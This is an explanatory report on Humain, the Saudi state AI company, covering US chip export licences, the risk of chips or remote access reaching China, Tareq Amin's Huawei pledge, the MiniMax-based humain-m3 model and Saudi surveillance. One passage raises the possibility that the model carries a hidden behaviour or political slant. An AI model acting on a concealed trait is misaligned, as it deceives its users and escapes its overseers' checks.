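# Criticisms of Humain and Saudi AI ambitions, and Tareq Amin's responses

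## Humain, Tareq Amin and the US chip licence

Humain (styled HUMAIN) is a Saudi artificial intelligence company that builds data centres, sells computing power and develops Arabic-language AI models. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched it on 12 May 2025. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the fund and the company, and Tareq Amin, a Jordanian-American telecoms executive, is its chief executive. Humain's data centres run on American-designed chips, and shipping the most advanced of these to Saudi Arabia requires permission from the US government.

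### The company and its owners

Humain launched the day before President Donald Trump's visit to Riyadh, as American executives gathered there for an investment forum. A day after the launch, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced a plan to send the company 18,000 of its top chips.

Humain was also meant to bring some order to Saudi Arabia's several existing state AI ventures, according to The Decoder's *Saudi Arabia founds AI company "Humain"*, which draws on the Financial Times. One of these, Alat, also under the crown prince, planned to invest $100 billion in AI hardware by 2030. PIF (2025) said in its May launch material that Humain would streamline data-centre projects, buy hardware and serve as an AI hub for industries such as energy, healthcare and finance. The regional business site Wamda (2025) reported that another state venture, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence,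 moved into Humain the same year.

PIF owned all of Humain at first. In October 2025 it announced that it and Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, would combine their AI programmes inside Humain (PIF, 2025), and the deal closed on 1 November 2026. According to the owners' joint release, reproduced in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026), PIF keeps 51% and Aramco takes 49%. Aramco is to contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets. The release does not include a value for those assets, so the cash figure is not enough to calculate a price for the whole company. The Saudi state controls Aramco, so Aramco is not an outside owner in any strong sense.

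Two of Humain's four lines of business are building data centres and running a cloud service. The industry measures a data centre's size by its electrical power, in megawatts or gigawatts (1,000 megawatts). The cloud service rents out compute, the capacity to train and run AI models, which comes from GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations at once. Customers use the GPUs over a network, and the chips never leave the building.

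The other two lines are software. Humain's main model is ALLaM, a large language model built for Arabic. Its 34-billion-parameter version was reportedly trained on more than 500 billion Arabic tokens (words or pieces of words). ALLaM powers Humain Chat, a free chat application. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) also lists Horizon computers and Humain One as consumer and business products, and names Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Cisco, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and Elon Musk's xAI as partners. At the end of August 2026, TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that systems built on AMD's MI355X chip were live in Saudi Arabia and serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond".

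Amin's background is in mobile networks. According to his biography at the Milken Institute, an American think tank, he worked at T-Mobile, was a vice-president in the carrier business of the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, and then held a senior technology post at the Indian operator Reliance Jio. At the Japanese group Rakuten, he launched the telecoms software company Rakuten Symphony in 2021 and became chief executive of Rakuten Mobile in 2022. He later ran Aramco's subsidiary Aramco Digital before taking over Humain in May 2025.

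### Why Humain needs permission

An export licence is permission from the US Commerce Department to ship controlled goods to a named buyer abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and grants the licences. The rules cover Nvidia's and AMD's advanced chips even though factories in Taiwan make most of them, because the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign-made goods that depend on American technology.

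The US chip controls are mainly meant to limit what China can do with AI. Officials worry about diversion, in which a buyer passes controlled chips, or access to them, to someone the United States has not approved. Remote access is harder to police than smuggling, because a Chinese company could rent time on chips in a third country without any hardware crossing a border.

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the chip and the destination. The bureau sorts countries into groups. Group D:4 covers countries that raise missile-technology concerns, and D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo, including China. The A groups are for countries that the United States trusts more. In October 2023, under President Joe Biden, the bureau extended its chip licence requirement to every country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) listed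 more than forty affected places, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the other four Gulf monarchies.

Under a licence requirement, the US can still approve chip exports, and its conditions can matter more than whether it approves them. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, got limited access to American chips under Biden, but only where Microsoft controlled the hardware. According to The Decoder, G42 could sell Microsoft services that ran on the chips but could not operate the machines itself.

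In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the bureau went further with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries. It would also have controlled the trained parameters, or "weights", of some frontier models (those among the most capable of their time). It exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that others can run and modify the models on their own machines.

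The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which the department had never enforced. The October 2023 licence requirement, a Biden-era limit that also covered the Gulf, stayed in place. A July 2026 Federal Register notice, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), confirms that the bureau was still enforcing chip licences for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule never came. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that a senior Commerce official told Congress that July that the administration had dropped the idea. The bureau did not formally rescind the Diffusion Rule until November 2026.

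Sellers of advanced chips still needed a US licence to ship them to Saudi Arabia, but the administration became more willing to grant one. It also began to make agreements with friendly governments one at a time, starting with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, the two largest Gulf economies. The UAE's agreement of May 2025 came with plans for a 5-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi, the first gigawatt of which was part of the launch.

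Under the November 2026 rule, US controls affect whom Humain rents computing to as well as what it buys. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulations' measure of chip speed, added up over one site or several linked ones. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived, in which case the operator may have to apply for the licence.

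### The November 2025 authorisation

Nvidia announced its Saudi plan in May 2025, and the US Commerce Department gave its approval on 19 November. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, which are Blackwell-generation chips.

The figure is a ceiling on purchases and does not show how many chips have arrived. "Equivalent" seems to allow other chips of comparable total power, but it is unclear whether the AMD systems now running in Saudi Arabia count towards the limit. The approval also depends on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which Commerce was still discussing with them when it made the announcement.

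According to a January 2026 policy memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, one gigawatt of computing capacity requires roughly 500,000 chips. At that ratio, Humain's allowance would fill about 70 megawatts. The 3 gigawatts that the company's owners say it will have by 2030 would require some 1.5 million chips, more than forty times the allowance. This estimate is rough, since newer chips tend to draw more power each and fewer would fill the same capacity, but no reasonable correction would close the gap. Humain will need further approvals, or different rules, long before it reaches its target.

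Mohammed Soliman, who wrote the memo, supports the sales and sees the approval mainly as a precedent, a legal route that larger shipments can follow. He also asked Commerce to publish the security requirements and set a timetable between approval and delivery, arguing that companies cannot plan large sites without them. Publishing the requirements would also bear on the whole argument about China, because outsiders cannot judge how strict the conditions are without the text. Commerce does not appear to have announced a second approval for Humain since.

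### What the UAE has and Saudi Arabia does not

The UAE has since moved ahead. On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department transferred it from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, a list of close partners that can receive many sensitive goods without a separate licence for each sale. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, linked the change to the UAE's growing role in US strategy towards Iran and to the business it would bring US technology firms.

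Since the 2023 chip rule exempts A:5 countries, one might expect the promotion to have freed the UAE from chip licences altogether. It did not. The bureau wrote a special provision that keeps the licence requirement for the UAE and then named the buyers who can do without one. As the notice in the Federal Register sets out, these are:

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned corporations;
- eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries;
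- G42 and its affiliate Core42, whose approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau decides otherwise.

To keep their status after that date, G42 and Core42 must either have become "U.S. companies" or apply again. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define what becoming a US company involves. Buyers on the list are still subject to separate controls on who ultimately uses the chips and for what.

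*Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reported that Saudi Arabia was not in A:5 in September 2026, and there is no sign that this had changed by early December. Humain therefore works under its capped authorisation, while G42 can for the moment buy without a licence.

Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to serve as the template if Washington offers similar terms to other Gulf states. In that case, A:5 status alone would do little for Humain. The UAE rule excludes state-owned corporations, and Humain is one, so it would need its own entry on the list, as G42 has. G42's entry came with an expiry date and pressure to become American. Soliman, who also works for the consultancy McLarty Associates, told Hancock that Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for such an arrangement. This is Soliman's interpretation, and Humain has not announced such a plan.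 The largest new shareholder since then has been Aramco, another Saudi company, whose investment raises money without reducing Saudi ownership.

### The three disputes

Critics in Washington, including members of Congress, argue that chips or computing sold to Humain could end up serving China. The company has tried to address this worry by pledging to avoid Huawei equipment. A separate objection is that putting large computing power in a state without elections or a free press, in a company chaired by the country's effective ruler, could strengthen surveillance there. It is also unclear whether Humain can build what it has announced before a planned share listing. That depends on money, chips and finding enough offtakers, the customers who commit in advance to buy a data centre's capacity and whose contracts lenders rely on.

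## Whether US chips or computing could reach China

Objections from Congress began within a day of Humain's launch. On 13 May 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, warned that chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the UAE could let American technology reach China. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmaker Criticizes Possible Chip Exports to UAE, Saudi Arabia*, he wanted other countries to adopt American AI, but under "strict national security safeguards". He thought the administration was planning too little oversight of two countries that trade heavily with China.

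Three days later, Krishnamoorthi and six other Democrats issued a joint statement, published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner as *Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly, Himes, Krishnamoorthi on Trump’s Middle East AI* (2025). They wanted to keep advanced chips from China and from "those who would grant remote access to China". The only company they accused of working with China was the Emirati firm G42, and they did not mention Humain.

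On 19 May 2025, eight Senate Democrats led by Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer wrote to the secretaries of commerce and state. They said that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had partnered with Huawei, held joint exercises with the Chinese military and built relationships with Chinese military universities. They argued that the Chinese military could therefore gain access to Gulf data centres and train models there for use against American troops. The senators gave sources for their claims about chip shortages and investment pledges, but none for those about Huawei and the Chinese military. All of their evidence concerned the two states, since Humain was a week old. This evidence is a fair reason to ask for safeguards, but it does not show that Humain has passed anything to China or intends to.

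Krishnamoorthi went further after the Commerce Department authorised Humain's chip purchases that November. In a statement for the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), he demanded a briefing and said the Saudi and Emirati buyers had "deep ties to Beijing", but gave no example involving Humain. He also said the sale came "without guardrails", although Commerce had announced security and reporting requirements, which remain unpublished.

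The administration answered in May 2025 that it would build the safeguards into the deals. According to The Media Line's *Senate Democrats Warn Against AI Chip Deals With Gulf States*, the Commerce and State Departments said that foreign data centres would need US-approved operators. Nvidia replied to the senators that the Gulf centres "will be built securely on American technology". David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, favoured a "trust-but-verify" approach.

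Whether such assurances are enough depends on how the technology could reach China. Someone could resell the chips, a Chinese customer could rent them remotely, or a Chinese partner or supplier could gain access from inside the data centre. A safeguard against one of these may not prevent the others.

### Reselling the chips

Resale is probably the easiest of these to police, because chips are physical objects whose location can be checked. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that inspections and location tracking could manage smuggling "pretty well".

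A server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server in Riyadh gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, about half the distance to the nearest part of China. A smuggler could try to defeat the check by stealing the secret key that identifies the chip and having another machine in Riyadh answer in its place.

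The Chip Security Act would require similar checks. A bipartisan House group that included Krishnamoorthi introduced it on 15 May 2025, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025). Tom Cotton, a Republican, sponsored the Senate version. The original bill called for the Commerce Department to require location verification for advanced chips, and for chipmakers to report any diversion they learned of.

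The bill's requirements have since loosened and its deadlines have lengthened. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, Commerce could satisfy the bill with "periodic" on-site audits instead of signals from the chips. Exporters would have a year after enactment to comply, up from 180 days in the first draft. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them.

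*Tech* (2026), a news report posted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, said in July 2026 that the act would be in a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill. Negotiators were still discussing it in mid-November, with the final text due in December. If it becomes law on that schedule, its basic requirement might not take effect until late 2027. Until then, chips sent to Humain are subject to whatever terms Commerce has set in private.

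The delay is partly due to a dispute over whether the technology works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him otherwise. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview, quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. The company sells a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could indicate which country a customer's chips are in.

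Even a working system would leave gaps. Rehman points out that audits need to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, or the operator can hide violations beforehand. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, notes that the draft did not specify how to verify a chip's location once someone had broken into the secure part of its hardware, or what would happen to users who faked the signal. The March 2026 text does tell Commerce to require reports of tampering and faking, but someone would have to notice them first.

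Someone also has to act on the report, and the Megaspeed case suggests that this can take years. US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, since 2024 over whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. The US Commerce Department put it and six linked companies on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). These were the first additions to the list in more than a year, and Republican senator Pete Ricketts publicly asked why it had taken so long. Singapore has also opened an investigation, according to Hindustan Times' *Singapore probes Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US adds firm to trade blacklist* (2026).

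Megaspeed says its business is lawful. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) also reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. If Megaspeed still needs a census after two years of investigation, the inspections evidently did not establish where every chip was. None of the blacklisted companies is Saudi, so the case is evidence about American enforcement rather than about Humain.

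### Renting the chips from a distance

A company in Shanghai could train a model on a chip in Riyadh, and location checks would not detect it because the chip never moves. Egan considered this the more worrying route. The Republican chairmen of the House intelligence and foreign affairs committees shared the concern, and in April 2026 they named remote access alongside smuggling as one of China's methods (House Intelligence Committee, 2026).

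The usual safeguard is customer screening, modelled on the rules that require banks to find out whose money they handle. When Egan spoke in May 2025, even American cloud companies had no duty to look closely into who was using their computing. She expected it to be harder still to ensure that a foreign operator screened its customers properly.

The main weakness is that buyers can use shell companies, which exist to hide who is behind them. Egan's example was TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most advanced AI chips, which made a large number of chips for Huawei because the order came through a shell company. This happened even though TSMC knows the chip business about as well as anyone and was shipping physical goods. A cloud provider sells hours of computing, so it has less evidence of who the real customer is.

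The remote-access rule of November 2026 gives the screening some force against a large customer that is openly Chinese. It is much less effective against a buyer whose documents show a parent company in a third country, or an approved customer that quietly resells its computing. Small contracts can also stay under the rule's threshold unless investigators connect them.

Approved operators are meant to cover some of this, because a trusted company that runs the machines can see unusual workloads and cut customers off. Georgia Adamson, a researcher at CSIS, told The Cipher Brief that American cloud companies would operate about 80% of the computing going to the UAE. She had visited an Emirati data centre and found the controls "robust" in many ways, and said many such sites bar Chinese nationals from entering.

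This protection looks weaker in Humain's case. The Commerce Department authorised Humain to buy the chips itself, and Humain runs its own cloud service for customers inside and outside Saudi Arabia. Humain would then be monitoring itself. That need not apply to all Saudi sites. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* described a joint plan by Amazon and Humain, worth more than $5 billion, for an "AI zone" with Amazon's own infrastructure. Where an American company controls the hardware and approves the customers, Washington has jurisdiction over the company responsible.

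### Chinese equipment and Amin's pledge

Amin's best-known answer on China is that Humain will not buy Huawei equipment. In October 2025, while Humain was still waiting for US approval, he said at an investment conference in Riyadh that he had given American officials detailed guarantees, including this one. "In our case, I will never do that," Amin, who once worked for Huawei, told Bloomberg in *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

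Network equipment carries a data centre's traffic and needs regular updates and maintenance, so a hostile supplier could use it to gain access. Amin's promise that Humain would not buy from Huawei reduces that risk from the supplier the United States worries about most. The promise did not cover other Chinese manufacturers, or equipment in the outside networks that connect Humain to its customers.

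The pledge is nearly irrelevant to the other two routes, because a data centre with no Huawei parts could still lose chips to smugglers or rent them to a Chinese laboratory.

MEXC's *Humain plans not to use Huawei chips to gain U.S. approval*, a repost on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, reports that Amin had shared Humain's security plans with US officials. He called the plans a "defense package" and said that putting one together was all he could do as a chief executive. He also described Humain's security as remarkably different from anything else in the region. The plans may well include customer screening and a count of the chips, but his reported remarks do not discuss either, so the public cannot check his description.

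Commerce approved the sale three weeks later, which suggests that officials found the package at least adequate, though they had other reasons to approve it, including the crown prince's visit to Washington that month. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026), a Middle East Institute memo, called for Commerce to publish its conditions and for common standards on physical security, cybersecurity and leaks to restricted countries. Publishing the conditions would help Amin because Commerce can enforce a licence condition but not a remark at a conference.

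### Would a refusal help China?

Supporters of the sales also argue that some leakage may be worth accepting, because if the United States refuses to sell, Gulf states will buy from China and build their AI industries around Chinese suppliers. Soliman argues that clear terms now would lead emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese alternatives. Egan partly agrees, despite her worries about cloud access. She says data centres are "sticky", so whoever supplies them first tends to keep the customer.

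In their May 2025 statement, Warner, Krishnamoorthi and their colleagues rejected the idea that China could fill the gap, saying its entire output of AI chips was smaller than the Gulf deals and each chip was worse. Those deals reportedly covered more than a million chips. China would find it much easier to match Humain's eventual allowance of 35,000 chips, at least in number.

Amin's conduct gives the critics some support. He promised to give up Huawei before he had an American licence, which would be odd if Huawei was a good substitute. This suggests that Washington had a lot of bargaining power and could have asked for more, perhaps including public rules on who may rent the chips. But Humain may never have planned to use Huawei's chips, in which case Amin conceded little by making the promise.

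Saudi Arabia is unlikely to side permanently with either the US or China. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, told Axios that the Gulf states "are always going to be hedging their bets". Humain did so with software sixteen months after its launch.

### A Chinese model on Saudi machines

On 3 September 2026 Humain announced humain-m3, an Arabic language model made by further training MiniMax-M3 on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. The Shanghai company MiniMax had released M3 as an open-weight model in June. Dou reports in *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* that the new model has 428 billion parameters, more than twelve times as many as the 34-billion-parameter ALLaM. It is a "mixture-of-experts" model, so only some of those parameters are active for any given word. Humain reported that the model averaged 89.37%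 on seven Arabic benchmarks, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It made a preview available to researchers and developers.

Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) took the release as a sign that the kingdom was deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing American partnerships. That seems right, but the technology here moves from China to Saudi Arabia, so the release differs from the leaks that Congress fears. Humain can run an open-weight model on its own servers without sending any chips to China. Users' questions can also stay in Saudi Arabia, whereas they would leave the country if Humain passed them to a service that MiniMax ran in Shanghai.

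That would be most of the story if Humain had simply downloaded M3 and trained it further by itself. However, Dou describes humain-m3 as "commissioned by Humain and delivered by MiniMax", so the Chinese company did at least part of the work. Dou does not report where the extra training took place, and the answer matters a good deal:

- If MiniMax's engineers trained the model on Humain's American chips, a Chinese developer had remote access to controlled hardware, although for a Saudi customer's project.
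- If they trained it on MiniMax's own machines, no access to Humain's chips was necessary, but the Arabic training text probably went to MiniMax.
- If Humain's staff ran the training in Saudi Arabia with advice from MiniMax, both concerns shrink, and the main thing to pass between the companies was know-how.

If Humain and MiniMax continue to cooperate, Humain could share the feedback it is collecting from researchers and developers to improve the model. The model itself could also have a hidden behaviour or a political slant. Anyone can test the published weights, but nobody can yet rule out such traits by examining the 428 billion numbers. Further training on Arabic text may change these traits without removing them.

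Humain-m3 also complicates the case for selling chips to the Gulf. Soliman wanted Gulf computing to stay "anchored to the American technology stack", the layers of hardware and software on which AI runs. Humain has shown that a customer can use American hardware to run a Chinese model. That may not bother officials who care mainly about where chips go, but it is disappointing for those who hoped chip sales would spread American AI.

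A few days after the release, Amin explained his reasons for using open models in *The 'Switzerland' of AI*, a Semafor interview (Martin, 2026). Martin said the United States had temporarily cut people off from some AI models, but did not name them. Amin replied that Humain could not soon build a frontier model alone. He said Humain had trained ALLaM on about 4,000 GPUs, while OpenAI had hundreds of thousands, and that Humain also needed more experienced researchers. In the meantime, Humain would be a marketplace for other developers' models, "a Switzerland for open models". Open weights, he said, gave him an answer "regardless of whatever geopolitical scenario comes our way".

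This is a good reply to the cut-off, because a company that rents access to a closed model can lose it overnight, whereas a copy of the weights on a Saudi server keeps working whatever Washington or the developer decides. The argument is less useful on China. Amin named two partners, the American company Reflection AI and the French company Mistral. He does not mention MiniMax in his published answers, though Semafor edited the interview for length. Two Western suppliers of open models would give Humain some protection against losing access, so Amin's reasoning does not explain why it also commissioned a model from a Chinese supplier. Performance in Arabic is a plausible reason, but he did not give it.

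Humain is also not neutral about hardware. It can collect models from every side, but it has promised to avoid Huawei and needs American permission for the advanced chips it plans to run them on. If officials in Washington came to see its work with MiniMax as a security problem, they could hold up its next chip licence without acting against the models themselves.

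## Computing power and surveillance under an autocratic government

Apart from concerns about China, one objection to Humain is that a Gulf monarchy could gain a say over how companies build and run the most capable AI. Another is that the Saudi state, which imprisons people for what they say, could use Humain's technology to monitor the population more closely.

### Control over frontier AI

A data centre is under the authority of the country where it stands, even if its chips were designed elsewhere. If much of the world's frontier computing were in Saudi Arabia, the government could favour some customers, set conditions on the models they trained, or cut customers off during a dispute. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) warned that careless deals could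 hand a strategic technology to countries whose interests "only partially align" with America's. They proposed judging each deal by the number of chips, who receives them, the security measures, and what the other government concedes.

Humain's chip numbers are not yet a concern by the two researchers' thresholds. They thought that tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be a manageable risk. They would worry at around 400,000 H100s (an older Nvidia chip that they used as a unit) within two years, which would put a company on track to build frontier-scale data centres. They considered Humain's first 18,000 chips too few to threaten the American lead. Humain was later allowed 35,000 GB300s. The researchers estimated that a GB200, the GB300's predecessor, is worth about 2.5 H100s, and at that ratio the later allowance equals roughly 90,000 H100s. The true figure may be higher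 because the GB300 is newer, but it is still far below 400,000.

Humain's plans are much larger. Amin wants 400,000 chips by 2030, according to MEXC, which would equal about a million H100s even if they are no faster than the GB200. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that a million H100s held by one company by 2027 could be enough for the world's largest training cluster. That many may well not be enough by 2030, since xAI was already planning to put a million GB200s on a single site when they wrote.

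Humain does worse on who receives the chips. The researchers preferred several competing buyers, or joint ventures with American companies, partly because a government would find it hard to seize many separate data centres and combine them. Saudi Arabia has instead gathered its state AI ventures into one company. However, Amin told Martin that Humain builds some sites to order for "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, which buy the GPUs themselves. This is closer to what the researchers wanted, though they noted that even American operators can see little of what customers do with the chips.

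Foreign developers are also starting to rely on Humain. In July 2026, Humain agreed to provide the Canadian company Cohere with dedicated computing power for "the next generation of frontier AI models", according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain, Canada’s Cohere join forces on AI infrastructure* (2026). Any model that Cohere trains in the kingdom will depend on the Saudi government's goodwill as well as Humain's service.

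Amin's promise to avoid Huawei meets one of the security tests, and the reporting that Commerce requires probably meets another. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also wanted companies that receive large numbers of chips to cut their financial ties to China. In 2022 the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, which has since joined Humain, put 776 million riyals (about $207 million) into a joint venture with the Chinese AI company SenseTime (SCAI, 2022). SenseTime now describes the venture as one with PIF, so it is unclear whether Humain holds the stake.

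The researchers also wanted Washington to get Gulf state funds to stop financing China's AI and chip industries. The conditions Commerce has announced for Humain cover security and reporting, and Saudi Arabia does not appear to have made any public commitment on such investments.

Supporters of the sales reply that the United States keeps control through its licences. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accept much of this argument. AI chips last three to five years, so a company that cannot buy new ones gradually loses its computing power. Humain is especially vulnerable to this because it needs many more chips than the United States has approved. Building a competitive frontier model also takes more than chips, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that many of the countries seeking them are short of AI talent.

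This leverage is real but slow to take effect, because chips already in Riyadh would keep running for years after a cut-off. Foreign companies with work there would also lose out. Washington clearly has the stronger position for now, and that would change only if Humain came close to achieving its 2030 plans.

### Who decides at Humain

Amin has given different impressions of how independent his company is. When he discussed the chip licence with Bloomberg in October 2025, he described himself, in MEXC's paraphrase, as chief executive of "a private entity". He may only have meant that export licences are a matter for governments. PIF owned all of Humain at the time, so the phrase was wrong as a description of its ownership. OECD's *HumAIn* (2026), an entry that the kingdom's contact point added to an international policy database, calls Humain "Saudi Arabia's national AI company".

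Eleven months later, Martin asked Amin whether Humain would raise its data-centre target. Amin gave a mostly commercial answer, saying he wanted to keep construction in step with customers' commitments. But he also said, "If I get asked by His Royal Highness to accelerate, I will absolutely accelerate."

Humain's chairman, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, is unusual in that he is also Saudi Arabia's prime minister and chairs the company's majority shareholder. Most chief executives would do what their chairman asked, so if he wanted Humain to take on a customer or project for political reasons, it is hard to see who inside the company could refuse.

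Amin hopes that third parties will eventually provide 70% of Humain's financing. Outside financing could make it harder to build data centres that lose money. It would do less to restrain how the state uses them, because ministries usually pay their bills, and that is lenders' main concern about a customer.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Tareq Amin is building HUMAIN into the Arab world’s most ambitious AI*, Amin said that independence from foreign technology partners "comes from owning our architecture, our models, and our vision". The interview does not discuss independence from the Saudi government.

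### Saudi surveillance and what Humain could add

A London court case gives unusually good evidence of how the Saudi state has spied on its critics. In 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, discovered that a Saudi operator it called KINGDOM was targeting dissidents abroad with Pegasus, spyware that takes over a phone, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. According to Citizen Lab's *Saudi Arabia Ordered to Pay £3m to London Dissident Over Pegasus Spying*, one target was Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi political YouTuber in London, whose phone was infected after he received messages containing KINGDOM's links.

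Al-Masarir sued in 2019, and the High Court ruled for him on 26 January 2026. His lawyers, Leigh Day (2026), say it awarded him £3,025,662.83, including compensation for an attack outside Harrods in August 2018. Freedom House's *TNR Watch* (2026) quotes the judge as calling the Saudi actions "grossly intrusive". *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (High Court, 2026) records that Saudi Arabia did not appear at the final hearing, so nobody argued its side. The court still had expert evidence on the hacking from Citizen Lab's Bill Marczak, whose expertise a judge had called "impeccable" in 2022.

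All this happened years before Humain existed and did not require a large data centre. The case is evidence of how the Saudi government is willing to use the technology it has.

People inside the kingdom face greater dangers. Human Rights Watch reported in *World Report 2026: Saudi Arabia* that the authorities had released dozens of people serving long sentences but still held many more for their speech, associations or beliefs. The authorities executed the journalist Turki al-Jasser in June 2025. The African Mirror's *Saudi Arabia has big AI ambitions* cited a 2021 US intelligence report which concluded that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, Humain's chairman, had approved the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The crown prince has denied ordering it.

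At least three human rights groups have criticised Humain by name. ADHRB's *US-Saudi AI Deal and the Dangers of AI Surveillance in Saudi Arabia* (2025) argued that the Nvidia deal would help Saudi authorities identify people from camera footage and social media posts, and that the kingdom should not get advanced chips at all. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights was more concerned about Humain's language model. Its *In the “AI race” human rights should not be left behind* (2025) warned that such models shape how people understand events and can generate smear campaigns. It predicted that, without human rights safeguards, investment in Humain would further restrict online activism.

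The Human Rights Foundation objected to Humain's partnership with Mistral and asked in its *AI for Individual Rights* newsletter whether the "sovereign AI" the companies promised could strengthen Saudi surveillance and censorship.

None of the three groups offers evidence that Saudi agencies have used Humain's chips, ALLaM or Humain Chat to monitor anyone, and there does not appear to be any public evidence of it. The agencies may well be customers, since Humain designs its products for governments as well as companies and consumers, according to the Saudi Gazette (2025). But they could just as easily use the products for routine work such as drafting letters.

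The inference about future use is still reasonable, because AI removes one of the main limits on surveillance, the time it takes to go through the material. An analyst who spends ten seconds on each social media post can read fewer than 3,000 in an eight-hour day. A language model could sort millions, pick out those that criticise the government, and summarise what one person has written under several names. With good speech recognition, it could do the same for phone calls.

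Arabic speakers have had some protection from automated surveillance because they chat in dialects that software has often handled badly. Humain's *Powering the Next Generation of AI* advertises speech recognition for these dialects. In *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, Nacar (2025) tested Humain Chat in five of them and concluded that the model generally understood what people wrote but often replied in formal Arabic, or even English. It did worse in Levantine and Moroccan than in the two Saudi dialects. Failing to reply in dialect would hardly matter in a monitoring tool, which only has to understand what people write.

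Humain's chips probably matter less for surveillance than its Arabic models. A few servers running an open-weight model could sort a great many posts, and the Saudi state could have bought those servers without Humain. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy similarly say that tens of thousands of chips are enough for sophisticated intelligence analysis, but that limiting countries to fewer is impractical because so many can rent that much computing power remotely. Refusing to sell chips to Humain might therefore slow the state's analysis of video from thousands of cameras, but it would not stop the state from monitoring text.

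The SenseTime venture is Humain's closest known link to surveillance technology. SenseTime develops facial recognition and has won a contract with Neom, the Saudi megacity project, according to Biometric Update's *SenseTime wins deals in Saudi Arabia in return for investment*. The joint venture works on smart cities and is building its own GPU cluster in the kingdom. Middle East AI News' *King Saud University, SenseTime MEA launch AI innovation centre* reports that PIF made the investment through a company that is now part of Humain. This corporate connection does not show that the venture uses Humain's computing or models.

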